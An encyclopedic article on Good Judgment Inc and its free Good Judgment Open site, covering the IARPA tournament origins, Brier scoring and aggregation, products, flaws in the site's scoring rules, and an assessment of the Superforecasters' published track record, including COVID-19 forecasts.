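# Good Judgment Inc and Good Judgment Open

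## From research project to company, and what the company sells

Good Judgment Inc is an American company that sells probability forecasts about world events and teaches clients to make their own. It picks its forecasters for their accuracy on earlier questions and calls them Superforecasters. There are nearly 200 of them, according to *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the company's guide for prospective clients. The company also runs Good Judgment Open, a free website where anyone can forecast. Both grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a university research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 the team competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

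### The tournament and the top 2%

Tetlock began scoring predictions in 1984. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from more than 250 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living (Gossett 2020, *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions*). They would have done better by giving every possible outcome the same probability. Mellers, who is married to Tetlock, told the magazine Luckbox that the two decided in the summer of 2009 to apply for an IARPA contract (*The Superforecasters*).

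The contract was for a program called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* gives the aim as more accurate, precise and timely intelligence forecasts, through better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts. Five university teams entered, and the program ran four tournaments in four years, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by members of the Good Judgment Project. Volunteers answered about 500 questions, such as whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by September 30, 2011. Teams that missed set levels of accuracy had to leave, and Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021) reports that only Tetlock and Mellers's team was left after two years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by the project's researchers, reports that their best algorithm beat the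 other teams by 40%, and beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%. It was also on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This figure is the least informative of the three, because a question with an obvious answer adds another correct forecast every day it stays open.

Eva Chen was a postdoctoral researcher on one of the losing teams, which had focused on algorithms. Chen later joined the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and tried to work out what it had done differently. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, the project first trained its volunteers to recognize cognitive biases, put them in teams and tracked their accuracy, and only then combined their forecasts by machine.

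Each year the researchers used this tracking to identify the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, named them Superforecasters, and put them in teams together for the following year, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes. Warren Hatch, who worked on Wall Street and had signed up through Tetlock's website, noticed that some of the better members of his team had left to join the Superforecasters. He began to copy their habits, explaining his forecasts in comments and revising them as news came in, and received his own invitation in the second year. Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA, told Popular Science that he had not expected such a group to emerge and doubted that anyone had.

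Selecting forecasters by rank always includes some who were merely lucky, and there would have been a top 2% even if every volunteer had been guessing. Their skill has to be judged by how they do afterward on new questions. The project could check this because it ran in yearly cycles, and researchers kept scoring the elite teams as they made new forecasts.

Tetlock and Mellers founded Good Judgment Inc in 2015, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette, the alumni magazine of the University of Pennsylvania, where both hold chairs. Hatch became its chief executive and Chen its chief scientist. The company applied to register "Superforecaster" as a US trademark on August 13, 2015, and GleanMark's *SUPERFORECASTER Trademark* dates the registration to June 21, 2016. The registration covers forecaster training, economic forecasting and business information. The word is older than the company. TrademarkDir's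 *SUPERFORECASTER Trademark* dates its first use to April 2012, during the tournament, and its first commercial use to November 2014. Researchers and journalists also use it loosely for anyone who forecasts unusually well, so a claim about "superforecasters" may not refer to the company's people.

### Scoring a probability

To rank forecasters, the project needed a way to grade a statement like "63% likely". It used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Lower is better. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a forecaster gives 63% to the first and 37% to the second. The first comes true, so the ideal forecast would have been 100% and 0%. The score is

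(1 − 0.63)² + (0 − 0.37)² = 0.137 + 0.137 ≈ 0.27.

The tournament used this original form of the score, which runs from 0 for complete confidence in the right answer to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one. Many later writers count only one side of a yes/no question, which gives 0.14 for the same forecast and a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on yes/no questions are always twice as high on the original scale, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same one. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes/no question gets 0.5 on the original scale and 0.25 on the later one.

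Because the score squares the gap, forecasters worsen their expected score when they shade a forecast toward certainty or toward a safe 50%. If someone believes that an event is 70% likely but states a probability *q*, the expected score on the 0–1 scale is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* is 0.7.

Calibration, a narrower measure than the Brier score, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them occur. Calibration takes many forecasts to judge, and good calibration alone is not worth much to a client. If half of a set of questions turn out "yes", someone who said 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which events were more likely. Clients pay for forecasts that move away from 50% in the right direction, which the Brier score rewards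 in addition to calibration.

### How a paid forecast is made

Clients usually bring concerns that are too vague to score. In Popular Science, Rieber gave the example of a US intelligence assessment that predicted "friction" would grow as China's military activity around Taiwan increased. Policymakers care about such a statement, but it includes no measure of friction or threshold for growth. The company's question writers therefore look for events that an outsider could check by a fixed date. Good Judgment Open, for example, asked whether, before April 16, 2023, a variant other than Omicron would account for more than 70.0% of COVID-19 cases in the United States. Nothing special was due to happen on that date, but the question needed a deadline. When a client wants a quantity, the writers divide the possible values into ranges, and forecasters assign a probability to each.

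One such question rarely covers a client's whole concern, so the question writers work with the client on several related ones. Popular Science gives the example of a pet store that wants to know whether cats will overtake dogs. It might get separate questions on whether dogs will lose popularity by a given month, whether cats will gain it, and whether cats' approval in polls will rise. The store then has to decide what to stock based on the answers, and it can easily decide wrongly even if the forecasters make no mistakes, because an accurate probability about a poll is only indirect evidence about sales.

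Next the company puts the questions to its Superforecasters on an internal platform. Marc Koehler, then a vice president of the company, told Gossett that each task went to about 40 of them in 2020. They share sources and argue in comments. Some build a computer simulation or a decision tree, though many of the best use little mathematics. They revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Koehler said that people who revise in small steps are more accurate than people who forecast once and never update. The teamwork also dates from the tournament. In Aviva Investors' *Superforecaster Warren Hatch* (2020), Hatch recalled that the researchers had compared people working alone, in teams and in a prediction market, and that those working alone did significantly worse than the others.

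The company then combines some 40 people's forecasts into one probability, called an aggregate forecast. Koehler explains that this helps because errors fall on both sides of the truth, so one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. This holds for independent errors, but if all 40 people have read the same misleading report, averaging preserves the mistake.

A plain average has a second weakness, which the project's researchers did address. Each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, and so stays closer to 50% than the pooled information would justify. As a group they are underconfident, even when many of them are overconfident individually. The remedy is to "extremize", or push the average away from 50%. One common method raises the odds to a power. An average of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. Squaring these gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. (The power of two is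 only for illustration; in practice researchers fit it to past questions.)

Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues published much of the method for combining forecasts. Gossett cites a 2013 paper, co-written by founders of the company, that set out a formula for combining forecasts and correcting the group's underconfidence. Later work showed the value of giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. Good Judgment describes its current algorithm as proprietary, so outsiders cannot know whether it still uses the published formulas, how much weight it gives to a good record, how quickly it discounts old forecasts, or how far it pushes the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%. Outsiders who see the final probabilities can score them once the events are settled, but they cannot reconstruct them from the individual forecasts.

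The company recalculates the aggregate forecast daily and shows it to the client on an online dashboard, next to a chart of its past values. Periodic reports can summarize the Superforecasters' reasons. The company promises first answers within days of releasing the questions.

Hatch himself expects the service to add little where plenty of public probabilities already exist, as with oil prices, or where a decision depends on secret information. Rieber added that a forecast cannot establish what is true now, such as whether a country has a nuclear weapons program, or explain why two countries would go to war.

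### The products

The standard product is FutureFirst, a subscription to the dashboard. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* describes it as access to all of the company's probability forecasts, with daily updates and regular commentary. A subscriber can also buy a single themed channel, such as "Superforecasting the Middle East" or "Superforecasting US Politics". In its review of 2024, Good Judgment reported growing interest in these channels and said that they come with an API, which lets a client's software fetch the forecasts automatically. Subscribers all see the same questions, which suits an investor who wants to follow elections and central banks. A firm that needs forecasts about its own concerns can buy custom questions, made in the way just described. A client can also put questions to the public crowd on Good Judgment Open, either singly or as a set with the client's branding.

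Training is the other main line of business. Private workshops range from a two-hour lecture to the equivalent of a full day, and public workshops are open to individuals and small groups. The company also offers a self-paced online course, *Superforecasting Fundamentals*, and a program for senior managers, which The Kingbridge Centre's *Every Decision Is A Forecast* advertises as a joint offering with the company. Organizations that want to make forecasts internally can use a private copy of the platform, or have the company find and train the best forecasters among their employees through a service called Staffcasting.

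Some clients may be able to do that last job themselves. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, a researcher at Durham University Business School, accepts that Superforecasters are accurate but objects that there are too few of them and that they take too long to find. The project had used about 5,000 people over several years. He and his colleagues tried a smaller search, with 314 people over nine months, and found two who met their standard. Nikolopoulos told Popular Science that any organization could run its own contest in the same way. Two people are weak evidence for a claim about any organization, and a firm with 50 employees might find none. But his argument holds even without Superforecasters, because a company gains from knowing who its best forecasters are if they are better than average.

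The newsletter, *Good Judgment News and Insights*, is free, and its entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists no paid issues. It contains mostly short lessons on forecasting technique, interviews with Superforecasters and news of the company's services, including a sample of the alerts that FutureFirst subscribers receive. The forecasts reach a wider public through the press. The Economist has printed the Superforecasters' outlook in its annual preview more than once, and the company's review of 2024 gives "The World Ahead 2025" as the most recent example.

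### Clients, staff and prices

Few clients are known by name. Popular Science lists the sectors that have shown interest: finance, energy, logistics, philanthropy, defense and intelligence. The Kingbridge Centre's advertisement mentions Fortune 500 firms, governments and universities but names none. The clearest case is the investment manager Man Group, which gave a testimonial in 2021 for Good Judgment's sales page *FutureFirst™ signals what's likely to happen in the future*. Man Group wrote that it had used some ideas of Superforecasting in its investment practice for a while, and had noticed the previous fall that the company was early to spot improving sentiment toward coronavirus vaccines. The testimonial is good evidence that Man Group followed the forecasts, but as a customer's remark on a sales page it is weak evidence of their value. Hatch has spoken at a briefing at Britain's Department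 for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs on how Superforecasting could support the country's biological security strategy, but this does not establish that the department hired the company.

Hatch told CardRates, a consumer finance site, that the company still recruits much as the project did. It looks for consistently accurate people, now mainly among the top performers on Good Judgment Open, and considers the quality of their contributions as well as their scores. The guide for clients calls the Superforecasters "professional" but gives no pay rates.

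The company's service descriptions also omit prices and invite the reader to schedule a consultation. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. He was writing about superforecasters in general, not quoting a rate from Good Judgment. His timescale of weeks may be consistent with the company's timescale of days, which is counted only from when the questions are ready.

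## How Good Judgment Open works and scores its users

The company finds most of its new Superforecasters on Good Judgment Open, so the site's scoring rules help decide who makes the paid forecasts. The site opened in 2015. A post from that September on the blog Unusual Predictions describes it as recently launched and estimates a 25% chance that its closure would be announced before 2017. In March 2026, the site listed contests due to run into 2027. Good Judgment's page for the *Nonrival Forecasting Challenge* calls the site the largest public forecasting platform of its kind but doesn't give the number of users.

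Questions come in themed collections called challenges, each with its own leaderboard. The challenges on Good Judgment Open's March 2026 list cover topics from armed conflict and the US midterm elections to music awards and sports. Some carry the names of outside organizations. The Economist had two on that list, one tied to its annual preview, "The World Ahead 2026", and another on the US Supreme Court. The Nonrival challenge was a joint effort with the newsletter Nonrival, which covered a new question about the economy or technology each week and asked readers to forecast the answer.

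The company writes the questions but takes suggestions. In February 2026 it opened *What forecasting questions should we ask?*, a thread in which users propose topics and vote for each other's ideas. It was the eleventh such thread.

Users forecast by entering a whole-number percentage for each possible answer to a question, and they can add a comment to explain their forecast. Other users can see the forecast and comment, as well as a chart of the crowd's consensus probability over time. The software, made by Cultivate Labs, counts only the last forecast a user makes each day.

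Sempere and Lawsen (2021) write in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that to become a Superforecaster, a user must rank in the top 2% of the site's forecasters, the same cutoff as in the tournament, and have made more than 100 predictions. A high rank alone may not be enough, because the company also considers forecasters' contributions.

### From daily scores to a rank

The site calculates a Brier score, on the original scale of 0 to 2, for each day a user has a forecast on a question. Users don't have to log in daily, because the site carries their last forecast forward until they change it. They cannot withdraw from a question after making a forecast. The user's profile page shows the average of the daily scores, which excludes days before the first forecast.

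Challenge leaderboards rank people by a relative score, which Cultivate Labs calls the Accuracy Score. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula. From each of the user's daily scores, the software subtracts the median of all users' scores for that day. It averages the differences and multiplies the result by the share of the question's days on which the user had a forecast:

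relative score = (user's average daily score − average daily median) × (days active ÷ days open)

Both averages cover only the days on which the user was active. A negative result is good, and zero means level with the crowd.

Suppose a yes/no question stays open for ten days and resolves "yes", and a user forecasts 60% for the first five days and 80% for the last five. The user's daily score is 0.32 and then 0.08, which averages 0.20. If the crowd's median score is 0.30 every day, the user's relative score is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. If the user had instead joined on day six with the 80% forecast, the difference from the median would be −0.22, which is multiplied by one half, the share of days the user took part, to give −0.11. Lower scores are better, so joining late would have given the user a slightly better result, because the 60% forecast scored slightly worse than the median.

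Users can't know on day one which days will turn out badly, because the scores depend on the outcome. But people who know nothing about a subject can expect to trail, so they do better to wait until they have read something. The weighting is meant to reward people who are right early, so it has the opposite effect for a user who is ahead from the start. If the median had been 0.40 for the first five days, forecasting 60% would have beaten it by 0.08 a day. Forecasting for the full ten days would then score −0.15, compared with −0.11 for joining on day six.

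The weighting also penalizes a forecaster less for being wrong late. Schuler and colleagues noticed this when they ran their own tournaments on the same software in 2019. In their example, two people give 25% to something that happens, one for both days of a two-day question and the other only on the second day. The first gets 0.50 and the second gets 0.25, a better score, even though the second person had an extra day of news and made the same mistake. Schuler and colleagues propose scoring every day without a forecast as 2, the worst possible score, and giving errors near the deadline more weight. This would remove the reward for waiting, but it would also push people to enter a forecast on the first day whether or not they had thought about it, since even a blind 50% scores 0.5.

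### Questions that close early

A more serious flaw affects questions that an event can settle before the deadline. Suppose a question asks whether a prime minister will leave office within a year. If the prime minister resigns after two weeks, the question closes, and those two weeks determine the entire score. If the prime minister stays all year, the same two weeks make up only 2/52 of the score. An early forecast that is too low can therefore worsen a forecaster's score far more than one that is too high.

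Sempere and Lawsen work through a case with these numbers. The event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise it does not happen at all. A forecaster who states probability *p* for the first two weeks and 0% afterward has an expected score, on the 0–1 scale, of

0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is about 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. A scoring rule is "proper" if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and this one is not. The distortion grows as the early window shrinks. For a 1% chance of something happening on the first day of a two-year question, the same reasoning gives a best answer of about 88%. (The paper prints 99.86%, because it enters 1% as 1 in its formula.)

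The paper's real example is a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before April 23, 2021. The crowd's probability started too high, which fits the incentive. This is weak evidence, because it is only one question and crowds can overestimate the chance of change for other reasons. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated the forecast on purpose. Forecasters may learn from their scores to forecast too high, or those who already tend to do so may rise in the rankings.

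When contacted about the flaw, Good Judgment replied that it already knew. It said it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during the original tournament, but other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that the internal platform used by Superforecasters has a proper scoring rule. The flaw therefore gives Superforecasters no reason to distort paid forecasts, though it can still affect who gets recruited.

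It may also have affected the research. Extremizing a combined forecast can improve a score of this kind without making the forecast more accurate, and the project adopted the technique while competing under such a score. In the paper's two examples, the gains from dishonest extremizing are about 6% and 11%, much less than the project's 40% lead over the other teams, which competed under the same rule. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the published findings is small.

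They propose that the site divide by the number of days the question was meant to stay open, even if it closes sooner. Questions that close early would then count for less. Metaculus, a rival site, already scores this way, and the lower weight confuses some of its users. The company's reply, as the paper reports it, includes no plan to change the rule on Good Judgment Open.

### What relative scoring rewards

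Sites compare users with the crowd because questions differ in difficulty. Someone who answers only questions with obvious answers can average 0.05 without special skill, while even the best forecaster will average 0.5 on coin tosses. Ranking people by their plain Brier scores would reward them for avoiding hard questions. A user who averages 0.32 would expect to worsen that average by forecasting any event whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they knew the probability exactly. Subtracting the crowd's median score removes most of this problem, since a hard question raises everyone's score.

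Some questions are more attractive than others, because users can gain most where the crowd is furthest from the truth. An earlier version of the critique, posted on a forum in 2020, gives the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October of that year. The difference between a 3% and a 0% chance of failure matters a great deal to people living below the dam. But if the crowd says 3% and a user is sure that the answer is close to 0%, correcting the crowd improves the user's score by only 0.0018, while good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more.

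Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, replied that drawing people to questions where they can improve the crowd's forecast is "exactly what we want". He conceded that the incentives were imperfect in some cases, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. A gain of 0.0018 worsens a good average if the leaderboard averages a user's relative scores, but it still helps if the leaderboard adds them up, in which case the worst that can happen is that people spend their time elsewhere. Gregory Lewis's *Challenges in Evaluating Forecaster Performance* (2020) describes the site's challenges as adding up the scores.

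Roesch also argued that users gain nothing by copying the crowd, because they would get about the same score by not forecasting. This is true on a yes/no question if they copy the median forecast, but it can fail on questions with more than two answers. If three people each put 100% on a different one of three answers, two of them score 2, so the median score is 2. A newcomer who gives each answer one third scores 0.67 and beats the median without knowing anything. The critics objected instead that agreeing with a correct crowd earns no points, even though it is useful because it makes the consensus harder for a later bad forecast to move. Users may conclude that they should disagree for the sake of it, although most people who think the crowd is badly wrong are wrong themselves.

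A second complaint is that users have a reason not to share information. A user who posts a revealing document helps everyone else catch up and so loses some of their own advantage. Sempere and Lawsen observe that most forecasts on the site have blank comments and suggest this as a possible reason. Another is that comments take time to write. Hiding an insight is also difficult because everyone can see the forecast. If someone with a strong record suddenly enters 100% without an explanation, others can guess that they have found something. Visible forecasts also make it hard to mislead people with a false argument while forecasting the opposite. The critics acknowledge that users of the site do collaborate and frown on people who seek an advantage at others' expense. The company also considers users' contributions when it recruits, which gives ambitious users some reason to share.

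A cruder way to gain is to open several fake accounts and have them make terrible forecasts on the questions the user has answered, which worsens the median score. The effect depends on the size of the crowd. Adding ten such accounts to 100 real users would move the median only from about the 50th-best real score to about the 55th. On a question with ten real users, 11 fake accounts would determine the median by themselves. Sempere and Lawsen describe this as a possible attack but do not report a case of it.

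The prospect of becoming a Superforecaster gives users another reason to gamble. Someone who wants to finish in the top few gains from a lucky extreme forecast, and finishing 80th is little worse for them than finishing 20th. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest of ten yes/no questions 10,000 times. One group of skilled forecasters randomly changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly. The advantage depends on the contest being short, so requiring more than 100 predictions should weaken it.

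*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) proposes contest rules that keep honest forecasting in each person's interest and are almost certain to pick the best forecaster when there are enough events. A related idea is to award prizes by lottery and give more tickets for better scores, so that any improvement in a forecaster's expected score improves their chance of winning. Roesch said that Cultivate Labs had tried lotteries and found them somewhat helpful.

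### What a score can show about skill

Luck strongly affects any single leaderboard. Lewis, who forecast on the site, placed in the top 0.1% on one set of questions and around the 60th percentile on another. In the second set, he beat the crowd on most of the unlikely events, but his poor score on one question of middling probability outweighed the rest. He found that the best performers on single questions were usually overconfident people who had forecast 0% or 100% on the first day and been lucky.

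The relative score also measures effort. Someone who is usually more accurate than the crowd can rank higher by answering every question on the day it opens. Forecasts about whether something will happen by a deadline usually need to fall as the deadline approaches, so a user who remembers to lower them every week scores better than one who forgets. A busy person may judge just as well on the day of a forecast and still rank lower. This is only partly a defect for the company, because its clients pay for forecasts that stay up to date. But the company could overlook people who would update diligently if it were their job.

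*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong relative performance, and notes that assessing people across many questions makes luck less important. A set of 100 predictions is good evidence of skill if they concern 100 unrelated events, but much weaker evidence if they are repeated updates on five questions or if most of the questions depend on the same election. The median is also easier to beat when the other forecasters are weaker, so beating a crowd of casual users does not show how someone would do among Superforecasters. Comparing the two groups requires both to answer the same questions, as they did on the 108 that Good Judgment compared in *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021).

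## The published track record, including COVID-19

In *Superforecasters*, Karvetski (2021) analyzed six years of forecasts for the company, comparing 219 Superforecasters with 14,179 users of Good Judgment Open. The 108 questions covered elections, economic policy, COVID-19 and other world events. The Superforecasters were clearly more accurate. The study is the company's main evidence that its forecasters have stayed accurate since IARPA's tournament ended in 2015.

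### The 108-question study

People who forecast late have seen more news, so Karvetski compared only forecasts that the two groups made on the same question on the same day. The average question stayed open for 214 days, and both groups made at least one forecast on about 70% of those days. This gave 16,358 daily comparisons. For each one, Karvetski averaged the Brier scores within each group, then averaged the results across all days. A second comparison used the company's algorithm to combine each group's forecasts into an aggregate.

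| Measure (lower is better, except that a low spread can also come from copying) | Superforecasters | Site users |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of individual forecasts | 0.166 | 0.259 |
| Average error of the aggregate forecast | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| Spread of forecasts on the same question and day (standard deviation) | 0.046 | 0.102 |

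The Superforecasters' individual error was 36% lower than the site users', but their aggregate error was only 25% lower. The gap shrinks because combining forecasts helps most when people disagree. Suppose two people give 60% and 80% to something that happens. Their errors are 0.32 and 0.08, which average 0.20, but the average of their forecasts, 70%, has an error of 0.18. If they had given 50% and 90%, their average forecast would have had the same error, but their individual errors would have averaged 0.26. Site users differed from one another about twice as much as Superforecasters did, so combining forecasts reduced the site users' error by 0.064 and the Superforecasters' by 0.020. The remaining gap comes from mistakes that many users made in the same direction.

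The 25% figure is more relevant to a client choosing between the paid and free forecasts, because both are aggregates. On a yes/no question, an error of 0.146 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 73%, and an error of 0.195 corresponds to 69%.

The typical Superforecaster also had a lower error than the site's aggregate, 0.166 against 0.195. This is surprising, since a crowd usually beats most of its members, but the crowd may have been small. An average matched day had about six forecasts from site users and three from Superforecasters, and Karvetski does not say whether the aggregates also included forecasts from earlier days.

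Superforecasters were also well calibrated. When site users gave an outcome almost no chance (0.4% on average), it happened 6.5% of the time. The Superforecasters showed no such overconfidence, and Karvetski concludes that clients can take their probabilities at face value. The Superforecasters were also better at distinguishing outcomes that happened from those that did not, giving them average probabilities of 74% and 12%, compared with 68% and 16% for site users. However, these figures come from all 167,622 forecasts, which were not matched by day. Superforecasters made almost 11 forecasts per question and site users fewer than three, so the Superforecasters' figures could include more late forecasts, when the answer was nearly certain.

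Karvetski's finding that the Superforecasters' lead grew on harder questions is weaker than it looks, because the study measures difficulty by the site users' own errors. On days when users averaged 0.5, the score for a coin toss, Superforecasters averaged 0.28. When users scored 2, the worst possible, Superforecasters averaged 1.22, but almost any other group, including a second group of site users, would also have done better than the users on those days.

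Site users' average error 30 days before a question resolved was higher than the Superforecasters' error at any point up to 300 days before. Only long-running questions have forecasts from 300 days out, so the comparison is partly between different questions. If the long-running questions were easier, that would explain some of the Superforecasters' apparent advantage.

The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The matched sample contains about 145,000 forecasts but only 108 questions, and Karvetski gives no margin of error for the 36% or the 25%. A fair margin of error would be calculated by counting each question as one observation, or as less than one where several questions depended on the same event.

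The choice of comparison group matters more, because anyone can join Good Judgment Open. The site's average user in the study answered fewer than three of the 108 questions, while the average Superforecaster answered 25. Outperforming that group suggests that selection, practice and effort together make a difference, but leaves open how the Superforecasters would do against the site's best users or an equally committed team that someone else had picked.

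The study also does not isolate individual talent. Superforecasters work together more closely than site users do, so each person's forecast may already include what colleagues have found, which would reduce both their errors and the spread between them. The study therefore compares two ways of working as well as two groups of people. That comparison is useful to a client, who buys the whole process, but a firm that hired one Superforecaster to work alone should not expect an error of 0.166.

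The company wrote the questions, chose which to put on both platforms, ran the algorithm and published the result. It chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so it could not simply pick those its forecasters would win. But Karvetski doesn't state whether the 108 were all the questions the platforms shared, and outsiders would need the underlying forecasts to check the scores.

### COVID-19

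The pandemic gave the company its widest publicity. In January 2020, before the US lockdowns, its Superforecasters began forecasting the spread of the virus, and they continued through 2021. By August 2021, more than 40 of their questions had resolved, covering cases, hospitalizations and deaths in the US and worldwide, vaccines and treatments, US stimulus spending, and the return to normal life.

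The company says that governments, non-profits and businesses valued the forecasts. It is less clear who paid for them. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, signed a contract with the company in March 2020, which fits the timing of the forecasts, but it didn't state the contract's purpose when it mentioned it in a later notice.

Time called the forecasts "eerily accurate" in June 2020, and the BBC, CBS and Axios also covered them. In May 2020, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Superforecasters thought a vaccine was "still a ways off". Regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccines seven months later, in December. "A ways off" is too vague to score as right or wrong, so scoring the forecast requires the underlying probabilities.

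Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) scored nine of the questions, all about reopening. None had resolved when Time gave its verdict.

| What the question was about | Days open | Brier score | Share of days the right answer was the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person teaching in New York City schools | 149 | 0.007 | 100% |
| Next regular-season baseball or NFL game | 89 | 0.007 | 100% |
| Reopening of Disney's Magic Kingdom in Florida | 77 | 0.043 | 100% |
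| Passenger traffic at London airports | 258 | 0.083 | 74% |
| Tokyo Olympics | 351 | 0.086 | 95% |
| Passenger numbers at US airport security | 92 | 0.092 | 72% |
| In-person teaching at UCLA | 107 | 0.124 | 63% |
| Passenger traffic at Los Angeles airport | 282 | 0.151 | 57% |
| Next Bundesliga match open to the public | 123 | 0.298 | 49% |

The nine scores average about 0.10, and eight are below 0.2, the company's threshold for an accurate forecast. The baseball forecast is among the most impressive. The question opened on April 24, 2020, when Anthony Fauci, the leading US infectious disease expert, was suggesting that there might be no season. The Superforecasters favored June or July from the first day, and baseball returned on July 23. They reasoned that the owners and players had too much money at stake to lose the whole season, and that sports were restarting elsewhere, including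 baseball in South Korea. Similar reasoning worked for the reopening of the Magic Kingdom. One Superforecaster wrote in April that Florida would be receptive by June, and the park opened on July 11.

The Superforecasters went wrong for a while on the Bundesliga, Germany's top soccer league. The league resumed without spectators in May 2020, and the company asked when the public would next be able to attend a match. Many Superforecasters expected September, because of the money involved and because other countries were letting in limited crowds. By early July the group gave September, the correct answer, a high probability. Then, in August, Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out the return of fans, and Germany's health ministers agreed to extend the ban until at least the end of October. The Superforecasters moved away from September, but clubs admitted limited numbers of fans in the middle of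 that month.

The group had the right answer and gave it up about a month before the event, when forecasts are normally most accurate. This doesn't seem careless, since an announcement by the head of government is usually good evidence of what a government will do. The mistake was to treat a stated policy as nearly settled when the pressures that had pointed to September were still there. Frequent updating also makes a forecast vulnerable to misleading news, as happened here. Even so, a steady 61% on the right answer to a yes/no question would also score 0.298, so the forecast was poor but not confidently wrong.

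The review gives two scores for the Tokyo Olympics question, 0.086 in its table and 0.109 in its discussion, and doesn't explain the difference. Both are good scores for a forecast that had to last almost a year, through reports that Japan had privately decided to cancel. But the company calls a score "highly accurate" only if it is below 0.1, and it counts six such scores among the nine, which would drop to five if the Olympics score were 0.109.

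A larger problem is that the review doesn't compare the Superforecasters' scores with anyone else's. It compares their forecasts with public remarks from the time, such as a stock analyst's prediction that Disney's parks might stay closed until 2021. With hindsight, it is easy to find predictions from 2020 that were wrong. The people who made these remarks had not given probabilities for the same answers on the same dates, so the review cannot show how much better the Superforecasters were, or whether a well-informed amateur would also have scored 0.10.

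The nine questions are also fewer than a quarter of the total. The company chose them by subject and included its worst result, so there is no sign that it picked only successes. But it chose the subject after the outcomes were known, and people who were right about reopening may have been wrong about deaths or vaccines. The nine questions are related, too. Seven of them opened in April or May 2020, and a forecaster who believed that financial pressure would lead to reopening would have done well on several. All the questions in the larger set had resolved by August 2021, before the Omicron variant emerged that November, so they cannot show whether the Superforecasters anticipated it.

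### Contests with readers, bloggers and experts

Unlike the COVID-19 review, a 2023 Financial Times contest compared the Superforecasters with another group. The newspaper asked its readers and the Superforecasters ten questions about the coming year, on subjects from economic growth to the television audience for the women's World Cup final. About 8,500 readers and 95 Superforecasters took part. According to the company's account, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Superforecasters Financial Times 2023*, the Superforecasters received 0.91 and the readers 0.73 on the nine questions scored by then. Unlike with Brier scores, higher is better on this scale, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

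Those averages aren't a fair comparison, because the Superforecasters kept updating their forecasts all year while the readers' poll closed early. The company acknowledges this and adds a fairer comparison that uses only the forecasts both groups had made by February 2, 2023. The Superforecasters still did better on eight of the nine questions. If the two groups had been equally good and the questions unrelated, the Superforecasters would have had about a 2% chance of doing better on at least eight. This is reasonable evidence that they were better than a large crowd of newspaper readers, though the number of wins doesn't show by how much.

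The Economist published nine of the Superforecasters' forecasts in its annual preview for 2023. A year later, according to Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist*, the magazine wrote that they had been right on all eight that had resolved. Global growth was 3% and China's was 5%, and ruling-party candidates won in Nigeria and Turkey. The other four forecasts, which anyone expecting no dramatic change would also have got right, concerned events that did not happen: Vladimir Putin's removal, a British election, a clash over Taiwan and a Russian nuclear detonation.

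Marking forecasts right or wrong also ignores the probabilities. A forecaster who gave each of the eight outcomes 55% would have earned the same perfect score as one who gave each 99%. Good calibration shouldn't usually produce perfect results. If the Superforecasters had given 85% to each of eight unrelated outcomes, and those probabilities were accurate, they would have had only a 27% chance of getting all eight right. The ninth forecast was that the war in Ukraine would probably last beyond October 1, 2024, and it did.

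The latest set of forecasts with The Economist, for 2026, is more varied. According to Good Judgment's *What the “superforecasters” predict for major events in 2026*, it covers the war in Ukraine, US tariffs, the midterm elections, the Nobel Peace Prize and the chance that two of SpaceX's Starship vehicles would transfer fuel in orbit. (On the midterms, the company's own count for 16 Senate races put the Superforecasters slightly ahead of the betting site Polymarket, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports.)

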